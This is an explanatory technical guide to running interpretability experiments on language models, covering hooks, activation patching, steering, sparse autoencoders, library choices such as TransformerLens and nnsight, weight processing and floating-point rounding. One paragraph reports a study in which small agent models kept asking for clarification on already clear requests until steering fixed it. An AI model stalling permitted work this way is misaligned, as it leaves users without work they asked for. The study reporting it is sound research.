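# Engineering practices for experiments on the internals of language models

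## What does an experiment on a model's internals do, step by step?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a score to every word or word fragment that could come next. To produce these scores, it computes many intermediate numbers called activations. Unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training, activations are computed anew for each input. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies weights and activations to try to work out how a model arrives at its output. Experiments in this field consist of running the model, copying out some activations, changing others, and measuring what happens to the scores.

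The code for these moves is often only a few lines long, but it can easily be wrong without raising an error and still produce a figure that looks publishable. Following one prompt through a model helps show how these mistakes happen.

### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are decoder-only transformers or close relatives of them. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by present standards, but it has the same basic layout and is still the usual teaching example. The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, which introduces TransformerLens, a widely used software library for such experiments, runs GPT-2 small on a sentence of 33 tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one, and the tokenizer turns each into an integer. The input is therefore a grid of integers with shape (1, 33), since the batch has one prompt and the prompt has 33 positions.

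The embedding step looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token, which gives a tensor (a multi-dimensional array) of shape (1, 33, 768). The dimensions are always in the order batch, position, width. The model keeps one vector per position, and every later component adds to it. This running sum is called the residual stream.

GPT-2 small then applies 12 blocks, each with an attention part and an MLP part. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) gives the equations for block $l$ at position $i$ of a modern transformer, and GPT-2 follows the same pattern:

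$$a_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\le i}^{(l-1)})\big)$$

$$h_i^{(l)} = a_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(a_i^{(l)})\big)$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream between blocks and $a$ is its value halfway through a block. Norm rescales a vector to a standard size before a component uses it. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions, and the subscript $\le i$ means it draws only on the current position and earlier ones. Attention has 12 heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every position, compares queries with keys to get a table of weights (the attention pattern), and uses those weights to compute a weighted sum of the values. The MLP, a small two-layer network, processes each position separately.

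After the last block, the model normalises the residual stream again and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary token. The score, or logit, of token $v$ is $z_v = \langle \mathrm{Norm}(h^{(L)}), W_U[v]\rangle$, where $h^{(L)}$ is the residual stream after the last block, $L$ (notation from *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson, 2026). A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The logits at each position predict the token that follows it, so only those at the last position predict a token that isn't already in the prompt.

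TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* reference page lists the shape at each of these points. For one 33-token prompt in GPT-2 small, the shapes are as follows.

| Tensor | Dimensions | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Token ids | batch, position | (1, 33) |
| Residual stream, attention output, MLP output | batch, position, width | (1, 33, 768) |
| Queries, keys, values | batch, position, head, head width | (1, 33, 12, 64) |
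| Attention pattern | batch, head, position, position | (1, 12, 33, 33) |
| Logits | batch, position, vocabulary | (1, 33, 50257) |

The model runs repeatedly to write more than one token. The pass over the whole prompt is called the prefill, and each decode pass after it produces one new token. Since attention only draws on earlier positions, the keys and values of old tokens never change, so the software stores them in a KV cache and each decode pass handles a single position. In the patching code of *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), an activation captured during prefill has shape (1, prompt length, width). During decode, the same code would receive (1, 1, width), so an instruction to edit position 12 would refer to a position that isn't in the tensor. A change made during prefill also persists into the decode passes, because the keys and values that later layers compute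 from the altered activation stay in the cache.

### Caching, ablation, patching, steering and sparse autoencoders

All these operations use hooks. A hook is a function that the researcher attaches to a named point in the model, and the software calls it whenever the forward pass reaches that point. The function receives the activation and may return a replacement. If it only stores a copy, the operation is called *caching*.

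*Ablation* replaces an activation with an uninformative value, either zeros or its average over a dataset. The TransformerLens demo sets the value vectors of one attention head in GPT-2's first layer to zero, and the model's loss (its average penalty for wrong next-token predictions) rises from 3.999 to 5.453. The head therefore contributes something to the model's predictions on this text, but we can't tell from the loss what it contributes, because zeroing removes everything the activation carried.

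*Activation patching* is more selective, because the replacement comes from a run on a different prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that handle the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence locates the parts that handle the language. Patching finds only what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of prompts determines what the experiment can detect.

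The direction of copying determines what the experiment tests. Copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one (denoising) tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way (noising) tests whether the behaviour depends on it. If the behaviour needs both components A and B, breaking A alone destroys it, but restoring A alone doesn't bring it back.

*Steering* adds a chosen vector $v$ to the activation at some strength $\alpha$:

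$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tests whether a model can detect interference with its own activations. The researchers add a concept vector at one of ten labelled positions, ask the model which position they changed, and compare the result with a run on the same text without the vector.

A method closely related to steering sets the activation's component along a direction to a fixed value. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, applied it to small agent models that kept asking for clarification when the request was already clear. Across five model families, the edit turned 72–100% of the needless questions in held-out episodes into correct actions. The same edit along random directions flipped at most one episode in 74, so the effect is probably not due to just disturbing the activations.

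A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) re-describes an activation before anyone changes it. It is a small separate network that encodes an activation $x$ into a much longer vector $f$, almost all zeros, and then rebuilds $x$ from it:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and variants of the design use other functions in its place. Each entry of $f$ is a latent. Researchers hope that a latent corresponds to something a person can name, and they call it a feature if it does. Zavattari and colleagues used a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B. To intervene, a researcher sets a latent to zero or to a chosen value and writes the resulting change back into the residual stream.

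### A patching experiment in numbers

In a standard example from the TransformerLens demo, the clean prompt is "After John and Mary went to the store ...", and the correct continuation is "John". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "Mary" with "John", so the correct continuation becomes "Mary". The measure is the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary" at the last position.

The following numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt again, but overwrites the residual stream entering layer 5, at the position of the changed name, with the values saved from the clean run. The logit difference comes out at 1.5. The usual score, which Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, is the restored share:

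$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{1.5 - (-3)}{3 - (-3)} = \frac{4.5}{6} = 0.75$$

A share of 0 means the patch left the corrupted behaviour unchanged, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Repeating the run for every layer and position gives a heat map. With the real GPT-2 small, the two baselines are 4.276 and −2.738. The map shows that the information is at the changed name in the early layers, until heads in layers 7 and 8 move it to the final position.

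The score is easy to misread even when the code is right. Shares from different layers do not add up to 1, because the same information passes through one layer after another and each can restore most of the behaviour. A negative share means that the patched component pushes against the correct answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026), a study of letter counting, found this for some late layers. Shares can also exceed 1, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes. If the two baselines are close together, the division magnifies small differences, so Datta and colleagues kept only prompt pairs whose baselines were more than 0.5 apart.

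### Four ways to get a wrong number without an error

**The code acts at the wrong place.** Suppose the researcher wanted to patch only what layer 5's attention adds, and that the true share for this is 0.1 (again invented). If the hook is on the residual stream after attention instead, the patch also carries over everything that earlier layers wrote there, and the share might come out at 0.75. The shapes are identical, so the code raises no error. The documentation can also mislead, because the TransformerBridge page lists the hook point `attn.hook_out` twice, once as the attention output and once as the residual stream after attention. The demo notebook contains a similar mistake. Its text describes ablating head 7, but its code ablates head 8, and the loss of 5.453 looks reasonable for either head.

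**The patch acts on the wrong token.** By default, TransformerLens adds a start marker before the prompt. A researcher who forgets to count it will patch one token too early, at the comma before the changed name. Activations at the comma depend only on the tokens up to that point, which are the same in both prompts, so the patch replaces them with identical values. The logit difference stays at −3, the share is 0, and the heat map makes the name's position look unimportant.

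*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports an extraction error in code that assumed every answer was a single token. For one model, Qwen2 1.5B, the tokenizer split several answers into pieces, so the code read a position that did not hold the answer. A classifier trained on those activations scored 0.50, which is chance, while classifiers for the six other models peaked between 0.74 and 0.85. The paper warns against concluding from the low score that the model was too small for the task until the extraction is corrected.

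**It acts with the wrong value.** In the same study, the patching code for StableLM-2 1.6B took its saved states from a misaligned list, so it injected nearly finished computation at every layer. In the worked example, this error would make the patched logit difference about 3 at every layer, which is a share of 1. The measured shares averaged 1.13 in the middle layers and 1.01 in the late ones. The paper treats any share above 1 as illegitimate, which is too strict. Its better argument is that recovery was uniformly complete from the earliest layers on, although one early patch cannot supply the computation of all the later layers.

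Ruscio and Thompson found a subtler error of this kind in an earlier version of their own work. Common software returns the last residual state already normalised, and their code normalised it again. When logits were rebuilt from that state, the top token matched the model's in only 16–88% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 96–100% after the correction. They had to change one of the paper's conclusions.

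**The hook changes nothing.** A hook that returns nothing is the normal way to read an activation without changing it. So a patching hook that edits a copy of the activation but doesn't return it is a valid read-only hook, and every share in the map is 0. This can be mistaken for evidence that no single site is responsible. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that setting SAE features associated with hazard cases to fixed values at layer 14 produced "exactly zero change", and attributes this to later layers compensating. That explanation may be right, but a hook that never ran would also produce zero change, so a null result like this needs separate proof that the activation changed.

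An intervention can also remain in a run that is meant to be clean, because hooks stay attached to the model until something removes them. If a run stops halfway with an error, its hooks may still be active in the next one.

### Why the figure still looks plausible

A mistake in this experiment rarely crashes the program, because the wrong operation can almost always still run. The numerical software checks that shapes, number formats and devices match, but the residual stream has the same shape at every layer, so any 768 numbers fit into any slot. The later layers turn whatever they receive into 50,257 logits, and the formula turns the logits into a share. Averaging over a few hundred prompts then smooths the curve. The researcher also can't compare the result with a known answer, because the experiment was meant to find out which layer matters. The faulty runs above gave shares of 0, 0.75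 and 1, each of which has a plausible interpretation.

The five bugs that Zavattari and colleagues list in their own code support this. Two of them, a model left on the wrong processor and a memory leak, stopped the program and put no conclusion at risk. The other three caused no visible failure. A loading error left an attention weight unfilled, so different prompts produced bit-identical activations at the last position. A missed stop signal made the unedited model look worse than it was, which made every edit compared with it look better. They say either of these two bugs would have produced a false conclusion. The remaining bug fed an SAE activations that the software had transformed, although the SAE had been trained on untransformed ones. They never measured the effect of this bug.

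The results of *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026), a study of why models use a word after an instruction not to, changed substantially after errors were corrected. In version 1, the patching code reused a cached state that earlier patches had modified. That version reported that restoring late-layer activations from a run without the instruction raises the forbidden word's probability. In the corrected experiments, the same patch raised the probability by up to 0.38 where the model had obeyed the instruction, but lowered it by up to 0.15 where the model had disobeyed. The share of failures attributed to the instruction "priming" the word fell from 87.5% to 27.2%, partly because the new version defines priming differently. Rana corrected several other errors in the same revision, so the comparison does not isolate the modified cache's effect on the patching result.

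## Should you wrap the original model code or reimplement the model?

Where you can attach hooks depends on which implementation of the model you run. Hugging Face hosts the weights of most open models and maintains `transformers`, the standard Python library for running them. Researchers can wrap the `transformers` code, experimenting on it directly, or load the same weights into a reimplementation written for interpretability. TransformerLens popularized reimplementation, but switched to wrapping the Hugging Face code in April 2026. Wrapping is now the better default for pretrained models, though it has its own silent failures.

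### What a PyTorch hook can reach

PyTorch, the numerical library that nearly all of these models use, builds a model out of modules. A module is an object with a `forward` function and usually some weights, and it can contain other modules. A GPT-2 block, for example, is a module that contains an attention module, an MLP module and two normalisation modules. When the program calls a module, PyTorch runs any pre-hooks on the inputs, then `forward`, then any forward hooks, which receive the inputs and the output and can replace the output.

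```python
def add_vector(module, inputs, output):
    return output + v

handle = model.transformer.h[5].register_forward_hook(add_vector)
logits = model(tokens).logits
handle.remove()
```

This adds a steering vector after block 5, which is enough for many experiments. But hooks run only at module boundaries, so they don't receive the local variables that hold intermediate results inside `forward`. The usual example is the attention pattern, which the attention module computes in the same function call as the weighted sum of the values.

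In some versions of `transformers`, the attention module returns the attention pattern as a second output. A forward hook can read this output, but editing it has no effect because the module has already used the pattern to compute the weighted sum. An experiment that edits the pattern this way would wrongly suggest that attention patterns don't matter at any layer or for any prompt.

The MLP in most recent models has a similar gap. It multiplies two branches together before a final projection:

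$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{act}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

Here act is a nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The three matrices are modules, but the product isn't. A researcher can still read or change the product with a pre-hook on $W_{\text{down}}$, since it is that module's input. This works only because the programmer happened to make the next step a module. If two later steps used the product, the researcher would have to replace it in both, and module hooks couldn't do that if either step were a plain function.

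GPT-2 has a milder problem. One module computes queries, keys and values together and outputs 2,304 numbers per position. The researcher has to split this output into three parts, then split each part into 12 heads. Splitting in the wrong order puts incorrect values in the tensors without changing their shape.

### Reimplementing the model with complete hook points

Neel Nanda created TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic, where an internal tool called Garcon had inspired its interface. Its original model class, HookedTransformer, is a separate implementation of the transformer. The code sends each intermediate value of interest through a HookPoint, a module that returns its input unchanged. Its only purpose is to give PyTorch hooks somewhere to attach:

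```python
pattern = self.hook_pattern(softmax(scores))
z = weighted_sum(pattern, values)
```

A hook on `hook_pattern` can now change the attention pattern before the model uses it. Other hooks can change the MLP's product, each head's queries, or any other value the programmer gave a hook point.

HookedTransformer also uses one implementation for all the models it supports. According to an early TransformerLens README, the reason is that interpretability code then keeps working when a researcher switches models by changing the model's name. The README also notes that this makes the model code hard to read, since one implementation has to handle many slightly different designs.

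Upkeep turned out to be the bigger drawback. In the release announcement *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026), the library's current primary maintainer, describes adding new models as the worst problem of versions 1 and 2. Someone had to map each architecture into the shared implementation by hand. By version 2.0, the library covered roughly two dozen model families, and the backlog of requests for others kept growing.

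Each mapping was also a chance to make a mistake. If the reimplementation differs from the original in some small way, it will probably still produce fluent text, and the researcher ends up studying a slightly different model from the one named in the paper. This is the strongest reason to prefer the original code. However, the Hugging Face version of a model is often a port of the developer's code, so wrapping it guarantees agreement only with the Hugging Face version.

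### TransformerBridge: the original code behind an adapter

TransformerLens 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, introduced TransformerBridge, which keeps the Hugging Face model and wraps it in an adapter. Each architecture's adapter records which Hugging Face module plays which role (embedding, attention, MLP, normalisation, block) and attaches hook points with uniform names. Supporting a new architecture now requires writing an adapter rather than rewriting the forward pass.

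Larson puts the coverage at 48 architectures and 9,000 models, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral, DeepSeek and the image-and-text model LLaVA, with preliminary support for Mamba, which isn't a transformer. Bryce Meyer, who led the redesign, said during its beta that version 2 supported about 200 models.

The number of supported models overstates how many anyone has checked. The commit history of TransformerLens' code repository, *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, records that the adapter for MiniMax-M2 matched the Hugging Face logits exactly, but on a tiny test model with random weights. The real checkpoints, with over 100 billion parameters, have a status of 0 until someone verifies them on bigger hardware. An exact match on a tiny model is good evidence that the adapter connects the right modules, but weaker evidence about memory, multiple GPUs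 or settings that differ between checkpoints.

Wrapping still involves some reimplementation. To expose values inside attention, the bridge contains its own attention code for some architectures, and that code can be wrong. Many models encode position by rotating pairs of numbers in the queries and keys, but they differ in which numbers they pair. According to the same commit history, the bridge read the setting for this in one family of attention designs but never applied it. Its attention output differed from the original model's by about 0.005 until a contributor noticed and fixed the error while adding support for GLM-4.7-Flash.

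Uniform names can also hide differences between models. Two translation models in the repository, Marian and M2M100, both multiply their token embeddings by a constant. M2M100 does this inside the embedding module, so its embedding hook returns scaled vectors, while Marian does it afterwards, so the hook with the same name returns unscaled ones. Embedding norms taken from these hooks are therefore not directly comparable.

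To support existing code, the bridge accepts the old hook names as aliases, so `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` and the new `blocks.0.hook_in` return the same tensor. Version 3.0 dropped several loading options, including the one for splitting a model over several GPUs, though the repository now supports multi-GPU loading again. HookedTransformer still works throughout version 3, but TransformerLens' *Model Tables* warns that the next major version will remove it. depscope's *transformer-lens*, a third-party package listing, lists 3.1.0 as the current release. Such listings can be out of date, and a release may lack work that is already in the repository, so a paper should state the exact version or commit it used.

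### nnsight, nnterp and pyvene

nnsight takes a different approach to wrapping. The researcher writes the intervention as if the activations already existed, and the library runs that code interleaved with the model's forward pass:

```python
with model.trace("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"):
    model.transformer.h[0].output[:] = 0
    hidden = model.transformer.h[6].output.save()
```

When the forward pass reaches block 0, nnsight pauses the model, sets the block's output to zero and continues. It then saves the output of block 6. The researcher has to write these steps in the order the model computes them, because a value can't be edited once the model has moved past it. Ordinary hooks can't reach values inside a function, but nnsight's `.source` feature gives access to individual operations in a module's `forward` code without rewriting the model.

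nnsight works with any PyTorch module. It can also send the same experiment to NDIF, a remote service that hosts models too large for the researcher's own machine. The current version is 0.8.4, from 23 November 2026.

nnsight keeps whatever names the original code uses, however. The list of blocks is `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` in Llama, so a script written for one fails on the other. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, presents a thin layer on top of nnsight that renames the modules. With it, `model.layers_output[5]` means the output of layer 5 in GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and others, more than 50 model variants in total, and the Hugging Face code still does the computing.

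nnterp standardises less than TransformerLens does. It covers layers, attention outputs, MLP outputs and, for some models, attention patterns. Dumas lists access to queries, keys and values among the features still to add, so head-level work on those needs plain nnsight. Access to attention patterns also depends on `.source`, and therefore on the names of variables inside Hugging Face's functions. If a developer renames one, the hook point can break. This is the price of tracing code that someone else maintains.

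pyvene, a library by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues from 2024, is declarative, as Dumas notes. Instead of writing a hook function, the researcher writes a specification (layer 5, MLP output, replace with the value from another prompt) and the library attaches the hooks. A specification is easy to store with the results and to vary over a grid of layers and positions. It suits interventions that fit the library's categories, and it is more awkward when the edit depends on something the model computed a moment earlier.

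### Weight processing changes the activations but not the predictions

Another difference between HookedTransformer and the original models was deliberate. When HookedTransformer loaded a model, it rewrote the weights into a mathematically equivalent form that is easier to analyse. TransformerBridge doesn't do this by default, so a researcher who moves from one to the other can get the same predictions but different activations.

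The first rewriting step is folding the normalisation. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean $\bar{x}$ of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $s$, then scales and shifts each entry by learned weights $\gamma$ and $\beta$:

$$n = \frac{x - \bar{x}\mathbf{1}}{s}, \qquad y = \gamma \odot n + \beta$$

The bold $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The next layer computes $Wy + b$. Multiplying this out shows that the scale and shift can move into that layer's own weights:

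$$W(\gamma \odot n + \beta) + b = \underbrace{W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)}_{W'}\,n + \underbrace{(W\beta + b)}_{b'}$$

So if a model uses weights $W'$ and $b'$ and its LayerNorm stops at $n$, the next layer's output is exactly the same, as is everything after it, including the output probabilities. The activation at the hook point after the normalisation does change, from $y$ to $n$.

For example, suppose a single entry has the invented values $n = 1.5$, $\gamma = 2$, $\beta = 0.5$ and a next-layer weight of 0.4. In the original model, the activation is 3.5 and it contributes $0.4 \times 3.5 = 1.4$. In the folded model, the activation is 1.5, the weight is 0.8 and the extra bias is 0.2, which also gives 1.4. If a researcher steers by adding 1 to this activation, the contribution rises by 0.4 in the original model and by 0.8 in the folded one. Since $\gamma$ differs from entry to entry, the same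 steering vector effectively has a different direction in the folded model, as well as a different strength.

Folding by itself leaves the residual stream unchanged. A second step, centring, changes it by adjusting the weights of every component that writes to it, so that the entries of each vector written average to zero. GPT-2's predictions stay the same because LayerNorm subtracts the mean anyway before any component reads the residual stream.

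Centring the residual stream can change which latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are active. Suppose the residual stream has only four entries, (5, 1, 3, −1). Their mean is 2, so the centred version is (3, −1, 1, −3). An SAE latent that adds the first two entries, subtracts 3 and applies a ReLU has the value 3 on the original vector. On the centred vector it gives −1 before the ReLU and 0 after it, even though the prompt is the same and the model is functionally unchanged. Centring can also affect linear probes and any method that measures the length of a residual vector or its angle to another vector.

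Centring doesn't affect simple steering in the residual stream. If a researcher adds $v$ to a centred vector, the next LayerNorm removes the mean of the sum, so the result is the same as adding $v$ to the original vector. A steering experiment that gives the same result under both conventions therefore doesn't show that an SAE will too.

The third default step centres the unembedding, which subtracts the average logit from every logit. The softmax ignores a constant $c$ that all logits share:

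$$\frac{e^{z_v - c}}{\sum_u e^{z_u - c}} = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Probabilities and logit differences stay the same, but individual logits shift, so raw logits from the two conventions aren't comparable.

Llama, Qwen and Gemma models use RMSNorm, which rescales a vector without subtracting its mean. Centring what components write to the residual stream would change these models' predictions, so it isn't an option for them. Their residual stream is therefore the same in both conventions, but a mismatch can arise at the hook points after normalisation. In GPT-2 and other LayerNorm models, a mismatch can arise both at those hook points and in the residual stream.

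The migration guide for TransformerLens calls the new default the biggest behavioural change in version 3. To get the old numbers, a researcher calls `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading:

```python
bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
bridge.enable_compatibility_mode()
```

The old processing makes it simpler to split a logit into the contributions of individual components, because no scale or shift sits between the normalised residual stream and the unembedding. Analyses of that kind written for HookedTransformer need the extra call. An SAE needs activations in the same form, processed or raw, as those it was trained on. Zavattari and colleagues gave processed activations to an SAE trained on raw ones. Loading an SAE trained on HookedTransformer's GPT-2 activations into a fresh bridge is the opposite mistake, and it raises no error because the old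 hook name still works and the shapes match.

Two quick tests detect this. The first is to average the 768 entries of a residual vector in a LayerNorm model. The mean is almost exactly zero if the weights are centred, and generally isn't otherwise. The second is to run the SAE on ordinary text and compare its reconstruction error with the published figure. This takes longer but doesn't require knowing which processing step to look for.

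### When `output[0]` changed its meaning

Wrapping the original code also exposes an experiment to changes in that code. For a long time, transformer blocks in Hugging Face's `transformers` library returned a tuple whose first item was the residual stream, so interpretability code often used `output[0]` to get it. Dumas reports that since version 4.54, Llama and Qwen layers return the tensor itself. `output[0]` still runs on a tensor, but it selects the first prompt in the batch.

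With a batch of 8 prompts, each 33 tokens long, and a model of width 4,096, the same lines of code do the following.

| Code in the hook | Block returns a tuple | Block returns a tensor |
|---|---|---|
| `output[0]` | All prompts, shape (8, 33, 4096) | First prompt only, shape (33, 4096) |
| `output[0][:] += v` | Steers all 8 prompts | Steers the first prompt only |
| `output[0][:, 5] = 0` | Zeroes token position 5 in every prompt | Zeroes entry 5 of the vector at every position of the first prompt |
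| `output[0][:, -1, :]` | Last position of every prompt | Error: too many indices |

Only the last line fails visibly. The steering line is probably the hardest to catch, because it steers only the first prompt in a batch, so a test with a single prompt passes. In the full experiment, seven of eight prompts run without steering, so the average effect is about an eighth of its true size and the steering vector looks weak. The ablation line zeroes one entry out of 4,096, which usually does very little, so a researcher could easily conclude that position 5 doesn't matter.

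Dumas writes that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, without giving a count. nnterp's load-time checks caught it on the first day. Its `layers_output` accessor always returns the tensor, whatever the block underneath returns. In plain PyTorch or nnsight code, the researcher has to handle both cases:

```python
h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
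assert h.shape == (n_prompts, n_positions, width)
```

The second line matters more than the first because it also catches unanticipated changes. Checking one module is not enough, because conventions differ within a model. In nnsight's current documentation, for example, a GPT-2 block returns a plain tensor while its attention module returns a tuple.

Pinning `transformers` prevents such surprises during a project, but only until the researcher needs a model that the pinned version lacks. Many releases add new models, including version 5.22.0, which was out by 29 October 2026, according to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026). A mid-project upgrade is a good time to rerun an old experiment and compare the results.

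### Why attention patterns need eager attention

Even with full access to a model's code, a researcher may be unable to read the attention pattern. Current models normally run fused attention, which does the whole calculation in one GPU program. The program processes the keys and values in small tiles, keeps running totals for the softmax, and writes out only the final weighted sum. Hooks and tracing tools can't read the full table of attention weights because it never exists in memory.

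Eager attention computes the same result in separate steps, storing the scores, then the pattern, then the weighted sum. Any tool that reads or edits patterns has to switch the model to this mode. In nnterp, researchers request it with `enable_attention_probs=True`. TransformerBridge uses eager attention so that its hooks can supply attention weights, as the reference page for TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package* explains.

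Fused attention avoids storing the full table of attention weights because the table can be very large. For a 33-token prompt in GPT-2, it has only 12 × 33 × 33 entries per layer. For an 8,192-token prompt in a model with 32 heads, it has about 2.1 billion entries per layer, which take up 4.3 GB in a 16-bit format. Caching the table for every layer would fill most GPUs. If an experiment needs attention patterns on long prompts, it is usually best to extract them for a few layers, immediately reduce them to the quantity of interest (say, the weight on one earlier token), and discard the rest.

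Eager and fused attention also round differently, so both runs in a comparison should use the same mode. Otherwise, part of the measured effect will come from the difference in rounding.

### Which approach suits which experiment

Plain PyTorch hooks are enough for caching or steering the residual stream of one model. They add no dependency and are hard to misunderstand, as long as the code checks shapes and removes its hooks. If the same experiment has to run on several model families, nnterp saves the work of finding the right module in each.

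TransformerLens is still most convenient for work on individual heads, where a researcher wants queries, keys, patterns and head outputs under predictable names. New projects should use TransformerBridge. The safest way to reproduce a paper that used HookedTransformer is to install the version the paper used. If that isn't possible, the researcher can use the bridge in compatibility mode and check a few published numbers before going further. A project that is nearly finished on HookedTransformer gains little from migrating.

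nnsight fits best when the model is new, unusual or too big to run locally, or when the value of interest sits inside a function that no library has a name for. It asks more of the researcher, who has to read the model's source code to find that value. The documentation for nnterp likewise sends its users to nnsight for anything complex. pyvene is a reasonable choice for large, regular sweeps in which each run differs from the next only by layer, position or type of intervention.

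Reimplementation remains the right choice for small models that the researcher trains from scratch, for example to study how a network learns modular addition. There is no original model to match, and adding a hook point at every value while writing the code takes almost no extra work.

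## How do you tell a rounding error from a bug?

Two runs that should give the same numbers often differ slightly. A wrapped model's logits may be 0.001 away from the original's, or a patch that should change nothing may move the output a little. Rounding is often the cause, but many bugs also produce small differences. The size of a discrepancy is therefore hard to interpret until the researcher knows how much rounding error to expect, which depends mainly on the number format.

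### How far apart neighbouring numbers are

Computers store a floating-point number as a sign, an exponent and a mantissa. The exponent selects a range between two consecutive powers of two, and the mantissa selects one of the evenly spaced values in that range. With $m$ mantissa bits, the distance between neighbouring values from $2^e$ to $2^{e+1}$ is

$$\text{step} = 2^{\,e-m}$$

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Step from 1 to 2 | Step from 64 to 128 | Step from 1,024 to 2,048 |
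|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 | 0.0000076 | 0.00012 |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.00098 | 0.0625 | 1 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0078 | 0.5 | 8 |

bf16 has 7 mantissa bits, so the values it can represent between 64 ($2^6$) and 128 are $2^{6-7} = 0.5$ apart. Suppose a researcher adds 0.2 to an activation of 100. The exact answer is 100.2, but the nearest bf16 values are 100 and 100.5, so the result rounds to 100 and the addition has no effect. In fp16 the result is 100.1875, and in fp32 it is 100.2 to within a few millionths.

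Part of a steering vector can disappear this way, because a few entries of the residual stream are usually far larger than the rest. The outputs of the model's own components can be lost in the same way. If twelve blocks in turn each add 0.2 to an entry of 100, the entry should end at 102.4, but in bf16 it stays at 100.

fp16 has finer steps than bf16 but a much smaller range. A value above 65,504 becomes infinity, and later operations can turn infinity into NaN ("not a number"), which then spreads to everything that depends on it. bf16 gives up precision to keep the range of fp32.

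### Why the batch size changes the result

Summing the twelve contributions of 0.2 before adding them to the entry of 100 gives a different result. They come to 2.4, and adding this to 100 gives 102.5, the bf16 value nearest to 102.4. So floating-point addition isn't associative, meaning that $(a+b)+c$ and $a+(b+c)$ can differ.

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of thousands of terms, and the order in which they are added can change the rounding. A GPU divides this work among many cores. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He argues that in a language model's forward pass, the GPU program fixes the order of addition regardless of which core finishes first. This contradicts a common explanation for varying outputs, that the order changes because the cores finish unpredictably. In his test, he multiplies the same two bf16 matrices 1,000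 times, and every result matches the first bit for bit.

The shape of the input changes the order in which numbers are added. With many rows in a batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself. With only a few rows, most cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial sums at the end. A prompt's activations can therefore depend on how many other prompts are in its batch, even though no information passes between prompts. A computation without this dependence is called batch-invariant.

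A demonstration by He multiplies the first row of a matrix alone, then multiplies the whole matrix and compares the first row of the result. The largest difference is 1,669. This rounding error is small relative to the partial sums, which reach about a billion before positive and negative terms cancel, but much larger relative to what is left after the cancellation.

On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are using it. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, always choosing the highest-scoring token, and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

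With batch-invariant kernels (a kernel is a single GPU program), all 1,000 completions were identical. These kernels add in the same order at every batch size, for instance by cutting a long sum into pieces of fixed length, so that only the number of pieces varies. They are also slower. Generating 1,000 short completions from Qwen3-8B on one GPU took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 with a version that had a better attention kernel. The lab hadn't put much effort into optimisation, so these 2025 timings probably overstate the slowdown the method requires.

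Researchers working on their own machine control the batch, so they can usually get exactly repeatable results by keeping every tensor shape fixed. Running the clean prompt alone and the patched prompts in batches of 32 is a mistake, because the measured effect then includes the rounding difference between the two shapes. Splitting a sequence differently, as cached generation does, can also change the order of addition and therefore the rounding.

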